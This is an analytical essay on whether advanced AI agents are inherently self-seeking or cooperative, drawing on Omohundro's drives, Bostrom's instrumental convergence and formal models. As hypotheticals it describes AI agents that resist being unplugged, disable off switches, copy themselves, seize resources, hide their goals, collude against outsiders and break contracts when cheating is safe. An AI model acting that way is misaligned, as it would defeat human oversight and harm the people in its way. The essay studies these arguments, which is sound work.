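# Whether advanced AI agents are inherently self-seeking or inherently cooperative

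## Stating the two claims so that they can be tested

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether highly capable AI agents inherently tend to pursue their goals at others' expense or tend to cooperate. The dispute goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems acquire drives to protect themselves and gather resources. Mark Waser answered in the same year that intelligence tends toward ethical behaviour. His 2009 conference paper, *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, restates that argument and calls acting ethically an "attractor" for goal-driven systems, a state they tend to move toward from many starting points.

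How far the two men contradict each other depends on what their words mean. An AI system that keeps every agreement only because others would catch it cheating could be called cooperative or self-seeking, depending on how we define those words, and no experiment can decide between the two labels until we define them. To be testable, each claim must specify whether it concerns goals or behavior, how many agents it covers, what "inherently" adds, and whom the agent is supposed to cooperate with.

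### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a woman might set her alarm for six so that she can catch a train to see her brother. Seeing him is her final goal, while getting up at six and catching the train are instrumental goals. We can tell they are instrumental because she gives them up once they stop helping. If her brother phones to say that he will drive over instead, she turns off the alarm and goes back to sleep.

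None of this requires a humanlike mind. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offers a rough test for whether a system has a goal: it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, a system that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream as a goal, and saying that a machine "wants" something need mean no more than that. Omohundro, in the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it runs on neural nets or theorem provers. Language models are a borderline case. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks they are not very agent-like on their own, but are more so inside a larger system where a user supplies an objective, the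 model drafts a plan and software carries it out, with updates as results come in.

"Advanced" means at least as capable as skilled humans across many tasks. It refers only to ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a similar way in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

Survival shows why the distinction between final and instrumental goals matters to this dispute. Most people want to go on living for its own sake. Bostrom points out that an artificial agent need not, but that under a fairly wide range of conditions it would have reason to continue existing, because it could then keep working on whatever it does want. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a system that wants to play good chess. It would play none once someone switched it off, so it should try to keep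 itself switched on.

### Goals or conduct

Calling an agent selfish can be a claim about its final goals (it wants its own wealth or survival as an end in itself), its instrumental goals (it wants wealth or survival as a means to something else), or its conduct (it takes what it can when its interests conflict with someone else's). People switch between these claims without noticing and end up arguing about different things.

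Omohundro's argument is about instrumental goals. The chess robot in his talk has the final goal of playing chess, which is not selfish. He nevertheless expects it to resist its owners' attempts to unplug it, to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources, because more resources help with almost any goal and nothing in a simple chess goal gives weight to the people it hurts on the way. Pointing out that an AI system's purpose is harmless therefore doesn't answer Omohundro, because his argument starts with a harmless purpose.

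Both sides can be right about instrumental goals, so those goals alone can't settle the dispute. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, report Waser as arguing that cooperation, collaboration and trade, like resources, are useful to agents with all sorts of final goals. Omohundro could agree. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) lists trade first among the ways a system might obtain what others own, followed by manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Wanting a resource therefore doesn't determine whether an agent will pay for it.

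In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that certain things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals; that a wide range of agents will probably pursue them; and that they will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money, in that he hopes for a monthly salary, but not at anyone's expense. Self-seeking conduct goes further than the second claim requires but need not go as far as the third. An agent that routinely shortchanges its partners is self-seeking even if it is not trying to disempower humanity.

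This report therefore uses both terms to describe how an agent acts when its interests conflict with those of others. An agent is self-seeking if it tends to advance its own goals in ways that leave others worse off when it can. It is cooperative if it tends to give up some of its own goals, for others' sake or for a joint arrangement, when it could get more for itself.

This report focuses on conduct because conduct is what affects other people and what observers can hope to see. Final goals are hard to identify in a complex system, and Thorstad grants that a system with goals its makers would dislike may have an incentive to hide them. Writers on misalignment (the mismatch between what an AI system is after and what people want from it) already differ over whether to focus on goals or behaviour. By Thorstad's account, Richard Ngo and Adam Bales define misalignment by goals that are undesirable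 from a human point of view, while Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives.

The restriction to conflict matters just as much, because when interests coincide, self-seeking and cooperative agents act the same way and their behavior doesn't show which is which. "Own goals" has to mean goals that compete with what the other party wants. Otherwise every agent would count as self-seeking, even one that gave everything away, since it would be advancing its own goal of giving everything away. "Tends" makes both labels dispositions. Judging a disposition by conduct has a limit, because a clean record covers only the situations that have come up, and an agent that has never had a safe chance to cheat might still take one.

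An early comment on Waser's argument similarly emphasizes what an agent gives up that it would otherwise have kept. In *Ethics as an Attractor*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2008) defines an ethics as a code that an agent could do without, and that leads it to do things that it believes will benefit others and that it reckons it would not otherwise do. For example, when he was five, he gave his little sister the toy he was enjoying most. Goertzel's definition is harder for an observer to apply because it depends on what the agent believes and how it reasons.

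### All, most or some

"AI agents are self-seeking" leaves unclear whether all, most or only some of them are. The claim that some are is too weak to argue about. Bostrom holds that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, and that building one that values only calculating the decimals of pi is no less possible and probably easier. If he is right, some agents could be self-seeking and others cooperative, so the "some" versions of both claims could be true together.

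The strongest version of either claim covers all advanced agents, and writers on both sides make it. Omohundro's paper says that certain drives appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". Alessandro Morari's *Intelligence Entails Ethics* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, for every physically realised intelligence operating in the real world. A universal claim is easy to test in one respect, because a single genuine exception disproves it. Omohundro's abstract allows for some exceptions by saying that "almost all" systems will protect their goals from modification. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a reference page from an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, lists others: an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and the weaker of two AIs with the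 same goal, which may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave the goal to the stronger one. These designs are odd, but they are enough to disprove "all agents seek resources and survival", though not "most do".

Tarsney gives the clearest account of what "most" refers to. He represents an agent's final goals by a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1 according to how much the agent values it. He then imagines drawing that function at random. The draw must favour no outcome in advance, so swapping the numbers between outcomes must leave the probability the same, and every region of possible functions must have some chance of being drawn. Roughly, something is a convergent instrumental goal if an instrumentally rational agent with goals drawn this way would more likely than not pursue it.

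As a toy example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left-hand door leads to outcome A, and the right-hand door leads to a room where the agent can choose between B and C. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals should treat A, B and C as equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a two in three chance that its favourite is behind the right-hand door. In this sense, most goals would lead the agent to choose that door.

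But developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random. If they all successfully train their agents to want A, every agent in existence will go left, even though most possible goals favor going right. A claim can therefore be true of most possible agents but false of most agents that people will build. Tarsney explicitly uses randomness to represent an observer's ignorance of the agent's goals, which makes it a reasonable starting point for a forecast but not a description of the goals real systems have.

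### What "inherent" adds

The claim that advanced AI agents are self-seeking, or that they are cooperative, can be read in three ways, from strongest to weakest. A tendency is inherent if it follows from being an advanced agent, regardless of training, instructions or circumstances. A tendency is a default if it appears unless someone prevents it, as iron left in the rain rusts unless someone paints it. A default can still be a good reason to take precautions. The weakest reading describes only the systems that companies happen to have built, which may owe their habits to the text they learned from or to the behaviour that their developers rewarded.

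Much of the literature that appears to describe advanced agents as inherently self-seeking describes only how they behave by default. Omohundro defines his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and in 2013 he recommended counteracting them by building systems with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement. Building systems with cooperative goals would be impossible if every advanced agent were self-seeking whatever its goals. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. He observes that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody says that they have a drive to do it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is more cautious still. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rejects both the claim that danger from AI is inevitable and the claim that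 something will go wrong by default, and argues only that the risk is credible.

Waser comes closer to claiming that cooperation is inherent. *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (Waser, 2014) restates his position that any sufficiently advanced intelligence with adequate foresight is guaranteed to realise that unconcern for others works only briefly before they turn on it. But he says that sociability wins "eventually", and concedes that a badly designed and insufficiently developed system could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem.

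Each reading needs its own evidence. One coherent case of an advanced agent that lacks a tendency is enough to show that the tendency isn't inherent, even if no such agent exists yet, so long as one really is possible. Evidence about defaults is hard to get, because one has to know what an agent would do if nobody had intervened, and every working AI system is the product of somebody's interventions. A claim that agents have a tendency "unless prevented" therefore has to specify what training counts as the baseline. A claim about existing systems is the easiest to check, since one can sample them, but it tells us the least about agents that nobody has built.

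To keep the claims testable, "advanced" has to describe only an agent's ability. If it also covered a tendency to cooperate, advanced agents would be cooperative by definition. In his 2009 paper, Waser proposes widening the meaning of intelligence to include the wish, as well as the ability, to share a life and work with others, and says that intelligence would then pose no existential risk. This may be a sensible goal for designers, but it doesn't show that capable agents are cooperative. A brilliant and ruthless planner would no longer count as intelligent but would be exactly as dangerous as before.

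### Cooperative with whom

An AI assistant deals with its user, the company that developed it, other AI systems, and members of the public who never asked for its services. Pleasing one of them may harm another. For example, an assistant that helps a customer get a refund he isn't owed is cooperating with the customer but not with the shop.

The word "cooperation" is most misleading when it is applied to AI systems cooperating with each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes collusion as generally a secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. Agents that were honest with one another but cheated everyone else would score well on a test of teamwork and badly on a test of fairness to outsiders. Goertzel thinks such a pattern is quite likely if one group is far more capable than the other. He suggests that ethical behaviour may take hold within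 each group while the stronger group exploits the weaker, and he accepts Waser's attractor only for agents of roughly equal ability. The definition of cooperation requires an agent to give something up "where it could take more", and an agent often couldn't take more from an equal that can retaliate. A test is therefore more informative when the agent's partner is too weak to retaliate.

Most AI agents at work act for somebody else, so an agent that is generous to a partner may be giving away interests that aren't its own. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a collection of test items on how AI agents are disposed to behave, scores collaboration against the agent's mandate. In one type of item, the agent can share what the task requires, withhold files that its partner needs, or open up repositories beyond what policy allows. Only the first is correct, so over-accommodating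 a partner counts as a failure, as does refusing to work with it. This is a sound standard for an employee, but it doesn't measure cooperation in this report's working sense, because an agent could get every item right out of loyalty to its principal without ever giving up an advantage for the other side's benefit.

### A purchasing agent under each reading

Suppose a manufacturer instructs an advanced AI agent to buy parts at the lowest cost over the coming years. The agent honours its contracts even when it later gets a cheaper offer, because suppliers give good terms to buyers they trust. Does honouring contracts for this reason make the agent cooperative?

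Suppose breaking a particular contract would save the agent 10,000 dollars, but if word got round, worse terms from other suppliers would cost it 40,000. A breach pays when the gain is greater than the expected loss, which here means whenever the chance that word gets round is below 25%. With an alert supplier, that chance is 90% and the expected loss is 36,000 dollars, so the agent keeps its word. With a small firm that is about to close, the chance is 5% and the expected loss is 2,000 dollars, so the agent breaks the contract for an expected net gain of 8,000.

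The agent was the same in both deals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the same conclusion from their formal model, in which agents trade and cooperate only as long as this yields more than taking the resources by force or other means. Bostrom warns of an agent that stops cooperating as soon as it expects to do better otherwise.

A twin agent is equally capable but has keeping its commitments as a final goal. Bostrom explains that an agent might even give itself such a goal, because being verifiably trustworthy lets it make good deals that partners might otherwise refuse. The twin keeps its contract with the closing firm and forgoes the 8,000 dollars. The two agents could behave identically with alert suppliers for years, and their records would differ only once they reached the deal where cheating is safe.

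| How one reads the question | Label for the original agent |
|---|---|
| Its final goal, low cost | Neither: the goal is not about itself or about others |
| Its instrumental goal, a good name among suppliers | Cooperative, as a means |
| Its conduct when a breach would cost more than it gains | Cooperative in everyday speech; no label in the working sense, as it gives nothing up |
| Its conduct when a breach would pay | Self-seeking toward the supplier |
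| Its dealings with the manufacturer it serves | Loyal; no conflict of interests to test it |
| Its part in a ring of buying agents that hold prices down | Cooperative with the ring in everyday speech, at the suppliers' expense |

The example involves one agent, so it supports only a claim about some agents. That agent is willing to break contracts because its instruction mentions cost but not promises. This willingness could be common among agents with such instructions, perhaps even their default, without being inherent. If the twin is possible, ability alone doesn't make an agent break contracts.

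Saying that advanced agents are *inherently* self-seeking or cooperative is a claim about every advanced agent, not just most of them. It must cover their conduct as well as their goals, and the tendency must follow from being an advanced agent. The "others" they affect must include both people and AI systems, whether weak or strong. This makes the self-seeking claim stronger than what Omohundro wrote. A claim about defaults needs to include the words "by default". The exact claims are as follows.

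According to the self-seeking claim, being an advanced agent is enough to make any AI tend to pursue its own goals at others' expense when it can, whatever its training, instructions or circumstances.

The cooperative claim is that advanced agents are inherently cooperative. Every advanced agent tends to give up some of its own goals, for the sake of others or a joint arrangement, when it could take more for itself. It does so because it is an advanced agent, regardless of its training, instructions or circumstances.

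## Working out whether both claims can be false

The self-seeking claim covers every advanced agent, so it is false if someone builds one that doesn't exploit others even when it safely could. That agent wouldn't support the cooperative claim, because we wouldn't learn from it how other agents behave, and it may not be cooperative either. Before weighing any evidence, we need to know whether at least one of the two claims has to be true.

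### Contraries and contradictories

Logicians sort out questions like this with the square of opposition, which goes back to Aristotle and relates four forms of statement: "every S is P", "no S is P", "some S is P" and "some S is not P". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) defines two statements as contradictories if they cannot both be true and cannot both be false. Contraries cannot both be true but can both be false. Aristotle's example of contraries is "every man is just" and "no man is just", which are both false if some men are just and others aren't. The contradictory of "every man is just" is "not every man is just", which is much weaker than "no man is just".

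The contradictory of "every advanced agent is self-seeking" is "some advanced agent is not self-seeking", which a single exception makes true. "No advanced agent is self-seeking" is a stronger claim because it rules out self-seeking agents altogether. "Every advanced agent is cooperative" is stronger still because it also says how all those agents behave. A critic who finds one exception has shown that some advanced agent is not self-seeking, but has made no case for the two stronger claims.

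A statement has only one contradictory, apart from rewordings, but it can have several contraries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Geach. "Every cat detests every dog" has as contraries both "no cat detests every dog" and "there is no dog that every cat detests", which differ in meaning. The self-seeking claim also has several contraries, including "every advanced agent is cooperative" and "every advanced agent lacks both tendencies". Anyone who treats the cooperative claim as *the* alternative needs a reason for choosing it over the other contraries.

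### Trying the test on ten agents

One can check whether two claims are contradictories by trying to describe a case in which both are false. If there is such a case, they are not contradictories, and the next step is to try to describe a case in which both are true. If there is none, the claims are contraries.

Suppose there are exactly ten advanced agents. Six are self-seeking, three are cooperative, and one is neither because it always picks the first option on a randomly ordered list, no matter who gains. Four of the ten are not self-seeking and seven are not cooperative, so "Every advanced agent is self-seeking" and "Every advanced agent is cooperative" are both false, which means the claims are not contradictories.

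The two claims can't both be true, so they are contraries. If both were true, each agent would have to take advantage of others in most conflicts of interest and also give way in most of the same conflicts. Even an agent that is generous to its allies and ruthless with everyone else can't count as both self-seeking and cooperative, because the claims concern its conduct toward others in general.

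This result doesn't depend on the agent that picks the first option. If that agent became cooperative, six agents would be self-seeking and four cooperative, and both universal claims would still be false. So even if every advanced agent must be one or the other, both claims could be false, because some agents could be self-seeking and others cooperative.

The claims "most advanced agents are self-seeking" and "most advanced agents are cooperative" are also contraries, meaning that they can both be false but can't both be true. If "most" means more than half, both are false when 40% of advanced agents are self-seeking, 40% are cooperative and 20% are neither. They can't both be true if no agent can be both self-seeking and cooperative, because two majorities of the same group must overlap. If six of ten agents were self-seeking and six were cooperative, at least two would have to be both.

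If every agent has at least one of the two tendencies, both "most" claims can be false only in an exact tie, such as five agents against five. With eleven agents, a tie is impossible, so at least one of the claims must be true. Whether an agent can lack both tendencies therefore matters far more to a dispute about most agents than to a dispute about all of them.

| Self-seeking / cooperative / neither | Every agent is self-seeking | Every agent is cooperative | Most are self-seeking | Most are cooperative |
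|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 3 / 1 | False | False | True | False |
| 6 / 4 / 0 | False | False | True | False |
| 5 / 5 / 0 | False | False | False | False |
| 4 / 4 / 2 | False | False | False | False |
| 0 / 0 / 10 | False | False | False | False |

The contradictory of "most advanced agents are self-seeking" is "at most half of them are", which is true in the last three rows, even the last one, where no agents are cooperative.

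### Readings on which both claims can be true

The test gives a different answer if "self-seeking" and "cooperative" describe instrumental goals, because an agent can want both resources and good relations with partners as means to its other goals. If all ten agents wanted both, both universal claims would be true. The claims would therefore not be contraries, and evidence for one wouldn't count against the other.

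The same thing happens if someone stretches "self-seeking" to cover any agent that pursues its own goals. Bishop Joseph Butler pointed out the problem in 1726, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* quotes. If every desire counts as self-love because it belongs to the person who has it, he wrote, then "no creature whatever can possibly act but merely from self-love". The self-seeking claim is then true even if every agent is cooperative, so it no longer gives anyone a reason to worry.

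Both claims can also be true if one is about possible agents and the other is about the agents that companies build, or if one is about the short run and the other is about the long run. A reader should check that two writers are discussing the same agents over the same period before concluding that they disagree.

### If there are no advanced agents

Someone might hold that no AI system yet matches skilled humans across many tasks, so there are no advanced agents. How would that affect whether the two claims are true?

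Modern logic treats "every S is P" as "for anything, if it is S, then it is P". If there are no S's, nothing can be an exception, so the statement is vacuously true. On this reading, if there are no advanced agents, "all advanced agents are self-seeking" and "all advanced agents are cooperative" are both true, so the two claims are not contraries. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* explains that once we allow empty categories, only the contradictories on the square keep their relation.

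On the traditional reading, "every S is P" has existential import, meaning that it can be true only if at least one S exists. If there are no advanced agents, both claims are false on this reading and true on the modern one. We learn nothing about AI from either result. Readers who want the traditional result can get it in modern logic by adding "and there is at least one advanced agent" to each claim.

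People often have good reasons to make universal claims about things that don't exist. *Module 3*, a chapter on Aristotelian logic from an open textbook, mentions a universal statement about deserters that is meant to ensure there are none. A warning that any superintelligence would turn on its makers can have the same purpose. If everyone heeds the warning and nobody builds one, the warning is vacuously true, but so is the claim that any superintelligence would be kind to its makers. The person giving the warning meant something stronger, that if someone *did* build a superintelligence, it would turn on them.

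Claims about what is inherent in advanced agents have to be read this way, as covering possible agents as well as existing ones. Medieval logicians distinguished roses in winter, which may not exist then but could and will again, from chimeras, which they thought could not exist because their definition contradicts itself. If no advanced agents exist today, they may be like roses in winter, and claims about what they would do can still be true or false in an informative way. But a writer who answers every counterexample by adding another condition to "sufficiently advanced" risks describing something that, like a chimera, cannot exist. Every universal claim about such agents would then be vacuously true, including the opposite of the one the writer wants to defend.

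### Where the "not" goes

"Advanced agents are not inherently self-seeking" means only that being an advanced agent isn't enough to make an agent self-seeking. If we move the "not" and write "advanced agents are inherently not self-seeking", the sentence means that being an advanced agent *prevents* an agent from being self-seeking. The meaning changes because "not" applies to "inherently self-seeking" in the first sentence but only to "self-seeking" in the second. Logicians call the part of a sentence that a "not" applies to the scope of the "not".

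The self-seeking claim is that an advanced agent must be self-seeking. Its contradictory is that an advanced agent needn't be self-seeking, and one of its contraries is that an advanced agent can't be.

Suppose 95 of 100 advanced agents are self-seeking because their developers rewarded them for profit and ignored the harm they did to others. The other five are just as capable but were trained differently, and they are not self-seeking. The claim that advanced agents are inherently not self-seeking is false, because 95 of them are. The claim that they are not inherently self-seeking is true, because the other five show that ability alone doesn't make an agent self-seeking. This second claim would be true even if all 100 were self-seeking, provided that different training could have produced an equally capable agent that wasn't.

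The claim that AI agents are not inherently self-seeking is therefore not reassuring, because it could be true even if nearly every agent in use were dangerous. It does imply that better training might help. Similarly, agents might not be inherently cooperative even if 95% of them cooperate because their developers trained them to.

People have long confused these two positions of "not". St Anselm, who died in 1109, complained about it. The Latin words for "it is not the case that he should take a wife" ought to mean only that a man is free to stay single, but people took them to mean that he should not marry.

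"All advanced agents are not self-seeking" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that none are or, as in "all that glitters is not gold", only that not all are. A writer can avoid the problem by using "no advanced agent" or "not every advanced agent".

### A precedent in the debate about human motives

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people for centuries. The Internet Encyclopedia's article on egoism defines the two sides in terms of ultimate desires, its name for final goals. Psychological egoism is the view that all our ultimate desires are for our own benefit, and psychological altruism is the view that some are for the benefit of others.

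Egoists accept that people help each other, and even that they want to. The article retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. He denied that this refuted his view, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. On his account, he wanted to save the piglets only to feel better. Helpful behavior therefore doesn't refute egoism, just as an AI system's harmless purpose doesn't refute Omohundro's claim.

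The philosopher Bernard Williams described a desire that fits neither theory. A "madman" wants a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in the cathedral. He doesn't want it for the pleasure of watching, and he might even arrange in his will for it to happen after his death. If this desire isn't about anyone's well-being, then not all ultimate desires are egoistic, and egoism is false. But the example doesn't show that anyone has an altruistic desire. If nobody does, altruism is false too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two theories are contraries, meaning that they can't both be true but can both be false.

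Such desires needn't be mad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* lists wanting great works of art to survive, wanting space exploration to continue and wanting to do one's moral duty. The philosopher Elliott Sober divides desires according to whom they are about:

- A self-directed desire is about oneself, such as wanting to avoid pain.
- An other-directed desire is about someone else, such as wanting a friend's suffering to end.
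- A relational desire is about oneself and someone else together, such as wanting to be the one who ends the friend's suffering.
- An impersonal desire is about no one in particular, such as wanting works of art to survive.

A person is a counterexample to egoism, but gives no support to altruism, if all their ultimate desires are self-directed or impersonal and at least one is impersonal. If everyone were like that, both theories would be false. Relational desires, such as wanting to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering, are harder to classify. According to the Stanford article, Stephen Stich and his colleagues use that example to argue that egoism and altruism are both somewhat vague. Other-directed desires are not always altruistic either, since a desire for revenge is about another person but is hardly a wish for that person's good.

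The psychologist Daniel Batson ran experiments to test whether people who feel empathy help for the other person's sake, trying to rule out selfish explanations one at a time. To rule out fear of disapproval, for example, his team led some participants to believe that nobody would know whether they had helped. The Stanford article objects that participants who believed in an all-knowing God could still have feared punishment for refusing.

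Ruling out every selfish explanation for helping wouldn't be enough to establish altruism, because people might also help to uphold a principle of fairness, to comply with a cultural norm, or out of habit without any ultimate desire behind it. Batson himself recognized that people might act on principle and thought there was no clear evidence either way. The Stanford article argues that defenders of altruism have barely started to rule out these other explanations.

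The analogy with AI agents has limits. Psychological altruism is a claim about some desires, so one altruistic desire in one person would prove it. The cooperative claim is more like egoism because it is about every advanced agent. It can therefore be refuted by one exception but not proved by one cooperative agent.

The human debate is also about motives, while the two claims about AI are about conduct. Williams's madman has an impersonal desire, but if he stole the chimpanzees, his conduct would be self-seeking. The purchasing agent's goal of low cost is impersonal too, yet it breaks its contract with the closing firm. Impersonal goals are therefore not enough to show that an agent can lack both tendencies. Showing that requires a separate argument about how the agent acts.

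### Hearing "not cooperative" as "uncooperative"

Although the logic is simple, people often treat a refutation of one claim as support for the other, perhaps partly because of a habit of language. In *The Singular Square*, the linguist Laurence Horn collects evidence that people tend to hear a plain denial as an assertion of the opposite. "He is not good" strictly means only that he falls short of being good, but listeners often take it to mean that he is bad. "She doesn't like fondue" usually conveys that she dislikes it, although it would also be true if she were indifferent.

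Horn explains many such cases by an unstated assumption. If people assume that a man is either good or bad, they can conclude that he is bad from hearing that he isn't good. That inference holds only if the either-or premise is true. Slogans such as "either you are with us or you are against us" state the premise openly and rule out neutrality. More often, the listener assumes it without noticing.

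The habit is stronger for favorable words. Saying that Pierre isn't nice suggests that he is nasty, but saying that he isn't nasty doesn't suggest that he is nice. Horn attributes this to politeness, since people soften criticism by denying something good instead of asserting something bad. He doesn't discuss "cooperative" and "self-seeking", but if they follow the same pattern, readers will be more likely to take a refutation of the cooperative claim as support for the self-seeking claim than the other way round.

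Negated sentences without "every", "most" or "some" are especially easy to misread. "Mammals don't lay eggs" sounds like a claim about all mammals, although platypuses lay eggs. "AI agents don't cooperate" likewise sounds as if none of them do, even if the writer only meant that not all of them do. "I don't believe that advanced agents will cooperate" usually conveys a belief that they won't, but the speaker may have no opinion.

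One way to check a sentence that calls an agent "not cooperative" is to add "but not self-seeking either". If the addition doesn't contradict the writer's own evidence, that evidence supports only the claim that the agent is not cooperative. Tessler and Franke (2020) quote a similar statement from someone who didn't think they were unhappy, "just not happy". Another check is to replace "not cooperative" with "it is not the case that the agent tends to give way" and see whether the next step of the argument still follows.

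Suppose researchers give an agent 100 chances either to take points from a partner or to give up some of its own. The agent always picks the first option on a randomly ordered list, so it takes points 50 times and gives them up 50 times. In their summary, the researchers accurately describe the agent as "not cooperative". In the discussion they call it "the uncooperative agent", and in the conclusion they count the result as evidence that advanced agents are self-seeking. But the agent gave up points as often as it took them, so they could just as well have described it as "not self-seeking".

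## Checking the case that agents are self-seeking

Most of the case for the self-seeking claim rests on the idea that an agent will usually get more of whatever it wants if it keeps running and controls more resources. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for this idea in words, and later researchers built mathematical models of it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, makes a separate argument based on natural selection. Each of these arguments could be correct without proving the claim, because an agent can want resources without taking them at anyone's expense.

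### From playing chess to robbing banks

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro begins with self-improvement. A chess robot that finds a better search algorithm plays better for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to improve its own software. But a botched edit could change its goals, which would spoil its whole future by its present standards. The robot therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goals are before it edits anything.

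He then argues that such a system will come to maximise expected utility, which means scoring every outcome, weighting the scores by probability and choosing the action with the highest average. An agent that chooses differently, he says, can lose resources and gain nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. Competitors can exploit such a weakness, so a system that can inspect its own design has reason to remove it before they can take advantage.

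From there the drives follow quickly. Taking up checkers would mean playing less chess, so the robot protects its goal, and it resists being unplugged for the same reason. Money and computing power would improve its play, and in 2013 Omohundro concluded that the robot would have a motive to rob banks and break into computers. To get from the motive to the robbery, the argument needs four premises:

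1. The robot's goal extends into the future.
2. More money or computing power would help it achieve that goal.
3. The robot knows this and has a chance to take some from others.
4. Neither its goals nor the risks give it a strong enough reason not to.

The fourth premise is that an agent will steal a resource if it finds the resource useful, but skill at planning doesn't make that true. Suppose stealing computer time would let the robot win 50 extra games, but its designers have added a penalty to its utility function worth 200 games for each theft. The robot would leave other people's computers alone, even though it would be as clever as before and would still want the computer time.

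Omohundro can accept this, since he expects the drives only "unless explicitly counteracted". He doubts that anyone could restrain a system by putting barriers around it. If its makers denied it access to its own code, it might build a second system to run the improved version. This is a reason to think the tendency would be hard to contain in an agent with the wrong goals, but not that every advanced agent has such goals.

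The step about rationality is also open to question. Tarsney assumes in his own work that agents maximise expected utility, but he is sceptical of the argument that optimisation must produce such agents because all others suffer sure losses. Even if it does, their goals need not be selfish. As he points out, expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, so an agent that ranks outcomes by how well its neighbours are doing can maximise just as strictly as the chess robot.

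An agent normally benefits from protecting its goals, but in some circumstances self-interest can also lead it to compromise on a few to preserve most of them. Omohundro suggests that a criminal system might agree to add law-abiding terms to its utility function to avoid imprisonment, and that a system defeated in war would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed.

### Means that serve almost any goal

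Bostrom's 2012 paper generalises the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Greater intelligence makes this more likely, because a more intelligent agent is better at recognising what would help it. The words "wide range", "many" and "likely" leave room for exceptions.

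Like Omohundro's drives, these goals are means, and the thesis doesn't require a selfish final goal. An article in Scientific American describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. According to the article, a wish to stay in existence is "not innate" in such a machine but follows logically from its having a purpose that it can't achieve if it is dead. Because every agent has a purpose, this sounds close to saying that the wish is inherent, but the purpose gives the robot only a reason to survive. The article goes on to say that the robot might disable its off switch or even exterminate anyone in its way. It would go that far only if the coffee mattered more to it than everything it would destroy.

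The meaning of "self-preservation" is also unclear for software. Bostrom argues that preserving a final goal is in one sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can make exact copies of itself need not care whether any particular copy survives. Suppose a company runs two identical agents and shuts one down while the other finishes the job. The first agent's goal is still achieved. Omohundro thinks that copies would usually still protect themselves, since each would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. If so, how hard an agent tries to survive depends on how much it trusts its replacement to pursue the same goal.

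Bostrom describes two ways to predict what a superintelligence would do besides considering convergent instrumental reasons. If its designers are competent, we can look at the goals they tried to give it, and if it began as a copy of a human mind, we can look at that person's motives. Convergent instrumental reasons are most useful when we know almost nothing about an agent's goals, and learning more may change the forecast considerably.

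### An agent with spare resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions are available there. Actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it chooses the feasible plan with the highest total.

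Suppose an agent wants a warehouse full of paperclips and doesn't care about a nearby village. Covering the village's fields with solar panels would take 3 units of energy and eventually return 10. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a "cheap lunch", because it uses some resources at first but eventually returns at least as many. They prove that if the agent has enough resources to spare and wasn't otherwise gaining anything from the village, adding a cheap lunch never makes the result worse by the agent's standards. The result is better if the 7 extra units let the agent do something in the warehouse that beats the original plan. In that case, the agent's best plan includes the panels, regardless of what the villagers lose.

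Some critics of Omohundro had suggested that a powerful AI would leave people alone, either because it had no interest in them or because the universe has plenty of resources for everyone. The model is a good answer to the first suggestion. Indifference doesn't protect the village, because an indifferent agent has no reason to pass up resources that would help it elsewhere.

The answer to the second question is weaker. In the model, extra resources have value only if they help the agent do better, so an agent that has already filled its warehouse may have no use for more. A defender of the self-seeking case can reply that real agents are never certain of success and could use more resources to improve their odds. How much harm they would do for a tiny improvement then depends on what else they value.

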